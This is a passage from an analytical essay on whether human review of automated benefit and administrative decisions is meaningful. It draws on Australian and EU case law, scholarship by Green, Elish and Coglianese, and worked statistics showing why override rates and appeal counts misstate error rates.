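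The draft has a gap that matters for benefits. The ICO says that a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information, and not if it "simply applies" a rule that a human has already set, such as a business's choice of which payment cards to accept. The ICO treats refusing housing support as plainly significant, but a program that compared income with a fixed limit might make no "decision" of its own, so the claimant would get none of the safeguards. The reasoning is that whoever wrote the rule made the decision, which is less convincing for the housing claim than for payment cards if the person who wrote the income test never thought about back pay.

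The ICO had apparently not issued a final version of the guidance by mid-July 2026. In its introduction to the draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the ICO says that the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### Forty-three minutes for two files

Data protection law asks whether a person was involved. Australian judges have gone further and asked whether the person had time to think.

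In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), two men asked the Federal Court of Australia to overturn the cancellation of their visas. Mr Carrascalao had come from East Timor at seven and had lived in Australia for 41 years. Mr Taulahi had come from Tonga at twelve and had a wife and two young daughters who were Australian citizens. Both men had criminal records and past links with motorcycle gangs. The Minister had first cancelled their visas in April and May 2016. At 4.15 pm on 14 December, the court set those decisions aside and ordered the men's immediate release, but the authorities did not release them. The Minister cancelled Mr Taulahi's visa again at 8.18 pm and Mr Carrascalao's seven minutes later.

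The judges worked out how long the Minister could have spent on the two cases. Officials emailed the files to his office at 7.37 and 7.43 pm. If staff took five minutes to print and collate the first file, he had at most 43 minutes until he signed the second decision. The files came to about 700 pages, which allows less than four seconds a page. Officials had drafted his reasons, and he signed both sets unchanged. Each set contained a statement that he had given "full consideration" to all the information before him.

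Both sides agreed that the Minister had to give the cases genuine consideration. The court held that this required an "active intellectual process" and that 43 minutes was too short for it. He could rely on accurate and sufficiently full summaries instead of reading every page. But he had to absorb the summaries and the draft reasons, which ran to 41 pages, and decide whether he needed any of the 658 pages of attachments. A fast reader could read 41 pages in 43 minutes, so the result depended on what else the court expected of him. The court stressed that only the Minister personally could use this power, that the men had no right to be heard first, and that the decisions would seriously affect their families. He had considered both cases some months earlier, but he gave no evidence of how much he remembered.

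The judges set the decisions aside despite the signed statements. They accepted that the Minister may have believed he had given the files full consideration, but held that his belief did not settle the matter. They were also readier to infer that he had not fully considered the files because neither he nor his chief of staff gave evidence. An American court would probably have started from the presumption of regularity and would not have expected the Minister to testify. In *Albathani*, the First Circuit declined to draw any inference from a figure of ten minutes per case.

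The evidence was much better than Albathani's, though. It concerned these two files on this evening, and part of it existed only because the court had demanded an explanation for the delay in releasing the men. The men still bore the burden of proof, and the judges said they would not lightly make such a finding. The judges rejected a narrower claim that the Minister had considered a letter from Mr Carrascalao's solicitor only nominally, because the letter was short enough for him to have considered. Jason Donnelly, in *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits*, criticises parts of the judgment but accepts the central finding. One issue in a later appeal, *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019), was whether the appellant had proved that the Minister spent only eleven minutes on his case.

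The court ordered the men's release but expressed no view on whether they deserved to keep their visas. The duty to decide entitles people only to have somebody judge their case, and that judgment may still go against them.

### A letter that nobody read

A year later, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the same court, the Federal Court of Australia, considered what follows if nobody makes a judgment and the result favours the citizen. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, of which some A$335,000 was interest on late tax. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official, Mr Celantano, discussed the request with Pintarich and then entered some information into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter, in the Deputy Commissioner's name, offered to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest, if Pintarich paid by 30 January 2015. Relying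 on the letter, he borrowed the money from his bank and paid on the last day.

Celantano had not read the letter before it went out. He said he had never decided to waive the interest and could not explain how the sentence about the waiver got into the letter. In 2016 the tax office made what it regarded as its real decision and waived only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the tax office had already decided the matter in 2014.

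All three judges agreed with Pintarich on the natural reading of the letter, but he lost two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision generally requires somebody to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. Nobody had reached a conclusion on the interest, so there had been no decision to waive it.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation of a human mental process behind every decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the act fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would regard it as a decision. Otherwise, he warned, an agency could disown what it had put in writing by pointing to what its official had privately meant. The majority accepted that the outcome might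 seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted they would be rare, given how much officials and software now depend on each other.

*Pintarich* is awkward for anyone who thinks that a signature without judgment decides nothing. The lack of thought helped the two men in *Carrascalao*, who wanted to undo a decision, but it hurt Pintarich, who wanted to keep one. If the housing software had wrongly approved the claim and the clerk had clicked just as fast, the department could cite the majority's reasoning in *Pintarich* to argue that it had never granted the allowance, even after the claimant had signed a lease.

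On the better version of the view, a failure to judge makes a decision open to challenge, but the decision stands until a court or a lawful later decision removes it. Until then, the agency cannot disregard its own letter. This is close to Kerr's position, and it fits McMahon's holding that the classifications the government took from ChatGPT were the government's own. *Pintarich* leaves some room for this view. The Deputy Commissioner chose not to argue that a decision had been made but was invalid, so the court did not rule on that point. The case also did not involve a law of the kind Kerr mentioned, under which a computer program's decision counts as the agency's own.

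### Duties to make oversight possible

Two newer sets of rules call for human oversight but do not require a person to decide each case. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, companies that build high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of *automation bias* (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article does not generally require anyone to do these things in a particular case. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

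Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits are high-risk under the Act. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amending law took effect in July. Until December 2027, a claimant in the EU who thinks that nobody considered her case has to rely mainly on Article 22 and national administrative law.

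OMB's Memorandum M-25-21 similarly lets US federal agencies meet its oversight duty through trained operators, a fail-safe and appeals. An agency whose officials approve outputs without reading them fails Kupor's functional test, but it can still run the system lawfully if the memorandum's safeguards are in place.

Article 14 and M-25-21 therefore support the view less than their language of human oversight suggests. They are closer to the position that the power to intervene is enough, though they usefully add that the human must be able to use that power in practice.

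### Whether "meaningful" can be proved

The main objection to this view is that "meaningful" is too vague to enforce and too easy to satisfy on paper. In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager issues a warning "following a review of that data". The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement but does not say what the review consisted of, so a glance at the data would fit the description.

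Organisations also have a reason to overstate human involvement in their systems. In *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), its draft assessment of the new guidance's impact, the ICO says that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" and so outside the rules. It cites a survey of firms using AI in which 84 per cent said they checked automated outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and not all of the firms' systems make decisions about people. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. The two groups are not directly comparable, but the contrast is a reason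 not to take reported checking at face value.

The court in *Carrascalao* acknowledged that judges applying a phrase as vague as "proper, genuine and realistic consideration" may be tempted to decide whether the official was right, which is not their job. A judge who dislikes a result can use the phrase to overturn it by finding that the official did not think hard enough.

Supporters of this view can reply that a court or regulator need only ask whether the reviewer had enough time, authority and information to think about the case, not how good that thinking was. Time, authority and information all leave evidence. In *Carrascalao* the judges used emails and an estimate of how long printing takes to work out how much time the Minister had, and case-management software would record this more precisely. *SCHUFA* illustrates a lack of information, since even a conscientious bank employee cannot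 have checked the factors and weights behind a credit score if the agency keeps them secret.

A written delegation is not enough to establish that a reviewer has authority in practice. Celantano had full legal power to waive Pintarich's interest, and a written delegation would have shown this, but he believed that anything above A$75,000 needed a senior officer's approval. An auditor would also need to ask reviewers what they believe they may do, and check whether clerks must write a justification when they reject a proposal but not when they accept one.

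These factors can expose the worst nominal review, but they are weak evidence that other reviews are genuine. A log of eight seconds proves that the clerk did not review the claim, but a log of eight minutes doesn't prove that he did, because he may have left the file open while doing something else. A department could train everyone, record every click and have a language model write individual reasons, and its clerks could still approve whatever they saw. The factors also don't show whether reviewers who have the time, authority and information actually catch mistakes, which would take experiments and measured detection rates to establish.

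Exposing the worst cases would still change a great deal, because so much review fails simply for lack of time. With two hundred files in an eight-hour day, the housing clerk has under two and a half minutes for each, even without breaks. If a proper review takes ten minutes, he can handle 48 files a day, and the department needs about four times as many clerks. If it cannot afford them, Article 22 lets it ask the legislature to authorise automated refusals openly, with safeguards, and it can then stop presenting the clerk as the person who decides.

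## The view that checking single cases is the wrong safeguard

Several legal scholars reject an assumption that the other two views share, that a decision's legitimacy depends on what the reviewer of that case did or could have done. Some doubt that hiring four times as many housing clerks would help claimants, because a clerk with ten minutes may miss the same mistakes as a clerk with eight seconds. Others think it matters more whether the department should be using the software at all. These scholars agree on little else, and some welcome automation while others want much less of it.

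### Oversight as cover for a flawed system

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

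Green found little evidence that any of the three approaches works. An agency can evade a rule against solely automated decisions by adding a token human reviewer. Research, including Green's own experiments, has found that officials with real discretion often follow wrong outputs and reject right ones. Reviewers are supposed to understand the system and avoid relying on it too much under the policies that ask for meaningful input, but explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. It is also strange to ask staff to check an algorithm's predictions when the agency adopted it because it predicts better than they do.

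Green argues that if reviewers don't provide the protection, requiring them does harm, because it reassures people about systems that agencies should repair or abandon. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, in sentencing. The court worried about the score's accuracy and due process, but relied on judges' discretion to deal with both. It upheld Loomis's sentence because, it said, the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that may not change any has no use.

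He argues similarly that if officials trust an algorithm only because staff will often overrule it, they should improve it or stop using it. A housing department that knows its program miscounts back pay should correct the program instead of warning the clerks.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, and a reviewer cannot look up the answers. The back-pay mistake is easier to catch because the payslips show it. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He leaves open how far better design could help reviewers. His evidence justifies making agencies prove that their reviewers catch mistakes, but it does not show that reviewers never catch them.

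### Blaming the nearest person

A required reviewer also gives an agency somebody to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technological system.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. The operators did make mistakes, but Elish argues that the attention to them obscured the choices of designers, managers and regulators.

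Green describes a case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the police investigation. The police chief also blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline.

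The housing clerk is in a similar position. He could have looked at the payslips, but he did not choose the program or the workload that left him little time to do so. If the department disciplines him, it can tell the claimant that it has dealt with the person responsible and go on using the same program. In a moral crumple zone, the most junior person who signed takes the blame, whereas in *Arthrex* the Director is responsible for an unread ruling.

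None of this excuses a clerk who approves a refusal he knows to be wrong. Green would judge operators partly by whether the agency should have used the algorithm at all, and whether anyone could reasonably have done the checking the agency expected.

### Judgment in the design

Coglianese and Lehr (2017) are much more hopeful about automation. In *Regulating by Robot*, they argue that US agencies could use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data, to guide and sometimes make decisions without breaking constitutional or administrative law. Much of their argument depends on the *objective function*, the mathematical statement of what the software should maximise or minimise. Officials have to choose this objective themselves.

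Suppose the housing software estimates the probability *p* that a claimant is not entitled to the allowance, and the department head considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrongful payment. The expected harm of refusing is then 4 × (1 − *p*), and the expected harm of paying is *p*. Refusing does less harm only if *p* is greater than 4 × (1 − *p*), which means greater than 0.8. If the head thought the two mistakes equally bad, the department would refuse whenever *p* was above 0.5. The head's weighting of the two mistakes therefore sets the threshold for thousands of claims before anyone makes them, and a clerk reviewing a single file does not choose it. That is a good reason to look for the official's judgment in the design of the system.

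Coglianese and Lehr then address the legal objections, beginning with delegation. Congress may delegate power only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. Courts have accepted principles as vague as the "public interest", so an objective precise enough for a computer should pass easily. Courts also distrust delegation to private parties, who have their own interests, but an algorithm is built to optimise the objective officials specify. Coglianese and Lehr consider it a measuring tool, and argue that an official who relies on it delegates no more than one who uses a thermometer to decide how cold to store fish.

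The comparison suits some decisions better than others. People agree on what a thermometer measures but may disagree about what counts as "hardship", and an algorithm trained on past decisions will copy whatever earlier officials took the word to mean.

The argument is also closer to the first view than it might seem. Coglianese and Lehr say that agency heads may rely on algorithms, as they may on subordinates, because they have to endorse the result or can override it. They say that humans keep ultimate control over regulations written with the help of algorithms as long as an official must sign them. They concede that officials may be unable to check a fast system as it runs, and may only be able to change it or switch it off afterwards. They therefore accept a human whose review may be nominal at the point where their argument depends most on human control.

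### Whether officials understand what they have bought

Coglianese and Lehr assume that officials know what they have specified. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, describe agencies whose officials lacked this knowledge. Arkansas replaced nurses' home assessments of disabled people with an algorithm. The algorithm reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems", and officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked.

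On the usual account, legislatures give power to agencies because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to a complicated world. Calo and Citron argue that an agency gives up both when it hands decisions to software that its officials can neither explain nor adapt. Congress could then, they argue, buy the software itself and would not need the agency as an intermediary.

Their criticism would apply even if an agency gave every claimant notice, reasons and a fair hearing, because it concerns why the agency should have the power at all. It also differs from the usual complaint about outsourcing, because a human contractor may be hard to supervise but can still know the subject, use discretion and give reasons.

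Calo and Citron want agencies to adopt technology only where it strengthens the reasons for having agencies. They do not want to ban automation or dismantle the agencies, which they think automated largely because legislatures underfunded them. They acknowledge that their examples come mostly from lawsuits, so these may be the worst cases or only the few that came to light. They also accept that officials could become experts in their own systems, though they are sceptical after two decades of evidence.

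The argument applies less well to benefits with fixed rules. A legislature that sets an income limit mainly wants officials to apply it evenly, and a clerk with two hundred files a day contributed little expertise even before the software was introduced. The argument applies better to the choice of objective. A department head who set the threshold at 0.8 and can defend it has used the judgment that the legislature wanted from the department, unlike one who bought a program with a preset threshold and never asked what it was.

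### Error rates in place of hearings

In the United States, a benefits claimant might also object that an automated refusal denies her due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh her interest in the benefit, the government's interest (including cost), and both the risk of a mistake and the likely value of further safeguards. Coglianese and Lehr think accurate software could do well on this test, because it may reduce mistakes and costs. In *Mathews*, which concerned disability benefits, 3.3 per cent of decisions were reversed on appeal, and the Supreme Court did not require a hearing before payments stopped. Courts have drawn no clear line since. One called an error rate of 18.96 per cent "slight", while an opinion in another case treated 11.67 per cent as a high risk.

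Reversals are also a poor measure of mistakes, as Coglianese and Lehr point out, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. Suppose the housing software wrongly refuses 1,000 claims out of 10,000, and one in five of those claimants appeals and wins. The department would record 200 reversals, or 2 per cent of its decisions, although it got 10 per cent wrong. Coglianese and Lehr suggest a delay between the software's result and the loss of a benefit, so that people can ask for a hearing first and the agency can compare its test results with reversals. They accept that *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which gave welfare recipients the right to appear in front of the deciding official before losing their benefits, may still rule out machine learning for state welfare.

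In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq asks whether people should have such a right at all. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he examines the possible justifications, including accuracy across the population and a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and finds each inadequate. He prefers a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. A fraud score is calibrated in the statistical sense if, for example, 80 per cent of the claims it scores at 80 per cent are fraudulent. Huq uses the term more broadly, to cover due process and privacy as well, according to a passage quoted on the legal blog Notice & Comment.

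Huq also warns that individual appeals can make a system less accurate. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines that the parents who complain about exam grades are mostly wealthy and that their children deserved the low marks. If human reviewers give in, more grades end up wrong. He concludes that review should examine how the tool performs overall and how to improve it, as well as individual cases.

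Even a well-calibrated system fails some individuals. If the department refuses every claim with a perfectly calibrated fraud score of 80 per cent, one in five of the people it refuses is honest and still gets no money. Human officials refuse honest people too, and *Assessing Automated Administration*, by Coglianese and Lai, points to well-documented errors and biases in human judgment. That is a reason to use whichever method makes fewer mistakes, but not a reason to deny an honest claimant an appeal. Huq's example shows only that a department should monitor who appeals and whether the reviewers get those cases right.

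Accuracy may also be the wrong test of legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt, in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that much writing on automated decisions confuses legitimacy with public acceptance, or with values such as fairness, accuracy and efficiency. They draw instead on theories of state legitimacy, including consent and democratic authorisation. By that standard, a fraud score that no democratic body had approved would not be fully legitimate, however accurate it was.

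### What a person can do that an audit cannot

Reuben Binns, a scholar of computing and law, makes one of the best arguments for keeping human judgment in individual cases. He appeals to *individual justice*, the idea that each person deserves a decision based on the facts of her own case and not only on those of people who resemble her. Suppose a housing claimant's income is above the limit on paper because wages go into a joint account that a violent former partner controls. Neither the legislature nor the programmers foresaw this, and it may be too rare for an audit to find. Her situation will count only if somebody with the power to act on it reads her letter.

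Solove and Matsumi (2024) also argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and that automated decisions lean too heavily on what can be counted. But they add that people often review algorithmic output badly. Together, these points favour having a person make the decision rather than approve the software's answer. Even Coglianese, who expects algorithms to make government more accurate, has warned that an automated state might be less empathic.

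Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what that person is there to do. The job might be to correct errors, explain the decision, treat the claimant with dignity, take responsibility or slow the process down. Someone who is bad at one of these jobs may be good at another. Green's evidence is mostly about correcting errors, so it does not settle whether a human is worth having for the other jobs.

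*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a 2026 research agenda from Lawfare, considers the value of slowing government down. Human officials can refuse unlawful orders and expose abuses, while AI systems will by default obey the officials who control them and keep government secrets. The agenda still leaves open the question of when requiring a human in the loop is a valuable way to make individuals accountable for what an AI system does.

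These arguments do little to justify the housing clerk's eight-second review. He does not correct anything, hear the claimant or give reasons, and his approval barely slows the refusal. Putting his name to the decision mainly makes him easy to blame. The department could rely on Crootof, Kaminski and Price only if it said which job it wants him to do and gave him the time to do it.

Green also leaves more room for human judgment than his criticism might suggest. He would sort decisions by how much discretion they need and algorithms by how trustworthy they are. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people alone should make it. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and an agency should bring in an algorithm only if studies show that it improves their decisions. Green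 and Binns therefore agree about many hard cases, and their main disagreement is with anyone who would automate a decision that needs discretion and then add a reviewer.

### Controlling the whole system

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would write a report explaining why the algorithm suits the decision and whether it crosses a "red line", meaning a use that is unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency would test whether people can provide it, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would do the job. It would then publish the report and wait for approval by the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and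 federal agencies could follow the procedure they use to make regulations, publishing a proposal and answering public comments.

A full system of control would need a few more parts, which the table applies to the housing department.

| Requirement | What the department would do |
|---|---|
| Named owner | Make one senior official answer for the choice of program and for its known faults |
| Published rules | Publish how the program counts back pay and at what probability it refuses a claim |
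| Testing before use | Run the program on old claims with known answers, including people with irregular wages |
| Audits | Have experienced examiners decide a random sample of claims afresh, before they see the program's result |
| Power to suspend | Let the owner stop refusals from going out, and keep enough staff to take over |
| Appeal | Have a person decide the claim again, and reopen similar refusals if the appeal exposes a fault |

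Audits and appeals catch different mistakes. If the back-pay fault affects 1 per cent of refusals, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected case (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At ten minutes a file, the audit takes one examiner 50 hours, or a little over six working days, which is little work to find a fault that may affect thousands of people. But if a problem affects one refusal in 10,000, the same sample has only about a 3 per cent chance of including a case. The woman with the joint account therefore needs to be able to appeal, and her letter needs to tell her enough to do so.

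System-level control can also become nominal, since a department head can sign a risk assessment with as little scrutiny as a clerk gives a refusal. In *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), the law professor Michael Karanicolas says that risk assessment works only if agencies carry it out in good faith. He notes that OMB's memorandum of April 2025 kept parts of the earlier policy but postponed the deadline for minimum safeguards to the following year, and he expects agencies that have lost many of their staff to struggle with monitoring. He recommends that agencies publish their assessments, consult the public before making irreversible changes, and plan how to retire a system, because a ruling against one unreliable program could cast doubt on years of decisions.

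The federal inventory has gaps in what it records about safeguards, which gives some support to his worry. Where information is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the safeguards exist.

### Whether the appointment cases would accept it

Before *Arthrex*, the Director of the patent office had much control over the system as a whole but could not reverse a ruling, and the Supreme Court held that this was not enough. By that reasoning, a housing department head would have too little control over human examiners if they could write the rules, order audits and suspend the examiners' work but could not reopen a refusal. Justice Thomas's broader test might have allowed this arrangement, but he was in the minority.

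The power to suspend has the same weakness as dismissal, since it leaves past decisions in place. It would be a stronger safeguard if the head could stop refusals before they went out. The Secretary in *Braidwood* could block recommendations in this way, though he could also dismiss the people who made them.

The department can satisfy *Arthrex* at little cost by leaving the head with the power to reopen any refusal, which the head need not use. It can then spend its money on testing, audits and appeals. If a court treated the program as the head's own tool, there might be no subordinate officer to supervise, and the appointment cases might not apply.

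Under other law, good design and regular audits cannot replace a hearing of the kind in *Morgan*, or human involvement under the ICO's draft guidance. In the EU, the department would have to persuade the legislature to authorise automated refusals. That would mean defending the program in public before using it, which is much of what Green wants.

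## What a low override rate shows

The three views disagree partly about facts. For an unused power of reversal to do more than satisfy the law of authority, the possibility of reversal should change what subordinates produce, and somebody should have to answer for the result. Requiring a person to decide each case protects claimants better if the people who examine files catch mistakes. Those who would rather control the whole system doubt that these people catch mistakes.

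Without more information, an override rate of 1 per cent does not show whether clerks are rubber-stamping decisions, as a critic may conclude, or the software is nearly always right, as a department may conclude. People are drawn to the rate as evidence because case-management software can count it automatically. The rates that public bodies report need the same caution.

### Three unknowns in one figure

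Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then:

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The first product is the mistakes the reviewer corrects, and the second is the correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrides. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) explains that people who rely too much on a system miss its errors, while people who trust it too little, or themselves too much, override accurate outputs.

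Suppose two housing offices each process 10,000 claims with different software, and that changing a wrong output always makes it right.

| | Northern office | Southern office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs (*e*) | 100 (1%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Wrong outputs caught (*d*) | 90 (90%) | 100 (5%) |
| Right outputs wrongly changed (*f*) | About 10 (0.1%) | 0 |
| Total overridden | About 100 | 100 |
| Decisions that end up wrong | About 20 | 1,900 |

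Both offices have an override rate of 1 per cent, but the southern office makes about 95 times as many wrong decisions. The rate alone cannot distinguish them, because it depends on three unknown quantities, and different combinations of these can produce the same rate.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) includes correction rates among the things to check about human supervision, but warns that a high rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight. If clerks in the northern office reversed one proposal in ten at random, their override rate would rise to 10 per cent, but they would catch only 10 of the 100 mistakes and would reverse 990 correct proposals. That would leave 1,080 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if there were no review at all.

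Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. In the northern office, where clerks catch 90 per cent of mistakes, *f* has to stay below about 0.9 per cent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly counts the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those that come from the AI. An office with accurate software therefore needs clerks who seldom override it, and good review there would produce a low rate. (This treats all wrong decisions as equally bad. A department that minds wrongful refusals more than wrongful payments might accept more spoiled outputs to prevent some refusals.)

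### Telling the two offices apart

The most direct method is a blind audit, in which experienced examiners decide a random sample of claims without seeing the earlier results. Comparing their answers with the proposals provides an estimate of *e*, and comparing them with the clerks' decisions provides estimates of *d* and *f*. In a sample of 300, the examiners would probably find about 3 wrong proposals in the northern office and 60 in the southern one.

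The sample has to include claims on which the clerk agreed with the program, since the mistakes that clerks missed are among them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements to find these. An auditor who looked only at overridden claims would wrongly rank the southern office above the northern one, because all 100 of the southern clerks' changes were right and about 10 of the northern clerks' 100 changes were wrong.

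*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that builds and tests other software, recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. A housing department could ask the clerk to do this for a random one in twenty claims, or ten of his two hundred a day, if it gave him more time for those ten. It could then track how often he and the program disagree when neither has influenced the other.

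Deciding claims again works well for the back-pay mistake because the payslips show the right answer. It works less well when the right answer is uncertain. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) raises this difficulty about fairness in particular. If two experienced examiners disagree about "hardship" in 15 per cent of claims, the program may disagree with either of them just as often without being any worse. The department should find out how often its examiners agree with each other before it counts their disagreements with the program as the program's mistakes.

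### Planting known mistakes

A department can also put known mistakes among the real proposals and count how many the clerk catches. This measures *d*, though not *e*.

Suppose the clerk catches all 60 planted mistakes. If he misses a share *m* of such mistakes, his chance of a perfect score is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰. That chance is 5 per cent when *m* is about 4.9 per cent, so a clerk with a higher miss rate would get a perfect score less than one time in twenty. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the upper 95 per cent limit on the risk as 3/*n* for samples larger than 30. Here the limit on the miss rate is 3/60, or 5 per cent. For a limit of 1 per cent, the clerk would have to catch all of 300 planted mistakes.

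Distinguishing the two offices takes far fewer planted mistakes. If each office received 20, the northern clerks would catch about 18 and the southern clerks about one.

If one clerk catches all 60 mistakes, that is evidence about that clerk. If the 60 are split among twenty clerks and each catches all three of theirs, the result is evidence about the group and could hide a weak reviewer. A clerk who misses 30% of mistakes still has about a one in three chance of catching all three.

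The planted mistakes also need to be as hard to spot as real ones. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people did programming tasks with an AI agent. Some tasks contained no defect, some a blatant one and some a silent one. The researchers separately measured how careful participants thought they had been, what they did to check the agent's work, and whether they found and dealt with the defect. Only the last corresponds to a detection rate. A housing department that planted only blatant mistakes, such as a missing signature, might conclude that its clerks were excellent reviewers even though none of them would notice the back pay.

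Clerks must not be able to recognise the test cases, and the department has to stop any planted refusal from reaching a real claimant. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends planting faults to keep reviewers alert. That is good for claimants, but clerks who know about the tests may check more carefully than before, so the results may not show how they used to work.

### Time and differences between clerks

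Two easier checks use records the department may already have. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends allowing more time for each decision than a competent reviewer needs, and comparing the median review time with the time allowed. If most mistakes in the housing offices show up only in the payslips, reviewers with a median review time of eight seconds could not be catching 90 per cent of them.

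Differences between clerks can also be informative if the office assigns claims at random, since each clerk then gets a similar mix. A clerk who handles 1,000 claims a week and overrides 1 per cent of them would change 10 on average, and anything from 4 to 16 could easily be chance. A colleague who changes 40 is either catching mistakes that others miss or overriding correct outputs. The comparison does not show which, but the department can use it to choose whose claims to decide again. If all the clerks have the same low rate, they may all be approving outputs without checking them.

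Regulators may not ask for any of this evidence. Langer and colleagues expect tests of compliance with the EU's AI Act to range from checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button and whether somebody has warned the reviewer not to trust it too much, and an office could satisfy both items with a reviewer who catches nothing. Experiments would measure whether reviewers catch wrong outputs, but they require expertise, their results may not apply to other settings, and they might need repeating after a software update or a change of staff. This is a serious burden for a small firm, but in a housing department where each clerk handles two hundred claims a day, 60 planted mistakes would take less than a third of one clerk's day, plus the time to prepare them.

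### Why appeals undercount mistakes

Appeals require more effort from claimants than any of these checks, but most departments already count them. The US government publishes both appeal results and assessments of refused claims for its food-benefits programme, SNAP, so the two can be compared. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, 17 per cent of decisions to deny, terminate or suspend benefits in the 2023 fiscal year were inaccurate. The figure rises to 44.5 per cent if faults in notices and procedure are included.

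In the same year, states reported 12,496 hearings that reversed a decision and 26,976 that upheld one, according to the agency's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program State Activity Report* (2025), which lacks figures for New York, Pennsylvania and Wyoming. These numbers are small beside the 21.1 million new applications and 17.2 million renewals a year that the agency's *0584-0064 Burden Narrative* (2023) estimates. If states refused only one new application in ten, a figure chosen for illustration, an error rate of 17 per cent would mean about 360,000 wrong refusals, or nearly 29 for every reversal.

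Coglianese and Lehr pointed out that many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. One likely reason is that the letter announcing the decision is often defective. The SNAP assessments found that 18 per cent of notices were inaccurate, 15 per cent were not specific, clear or understandable, and states sent no notice in 7 per cent of cases. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* adds that people may fear being worse off if they complain. Others may find it quicker to apply again than to wait for a hearing. Hardly anyone appeals against a benefit awarded by mistake, so appeals give almost no information about wrong approvals.

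The share of appeals that succeed, about 32 per cent in these figures, also does not measure how many decisions were wrong. People who appeal are not a random sample, and some win because they bring evidence that the original official never had.

In 2023, hearings reversed 2,589 decisions in Ohio and only 55 in Georgia, though each state had between 700,000 and 800,000 households in the programme. Georgia's lower number may not mean that its decisions were more reliable. The agency's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) puts the combined rate of errors in decisions, notices and procedure for the following year at 82 per cent in Georgia and 33 per cent in Ohio. The error rates and the reversals come from different years, and Georgia's rate could consist largely of bad notices. However, bad notices would help to explain why so few people there won an appeal.

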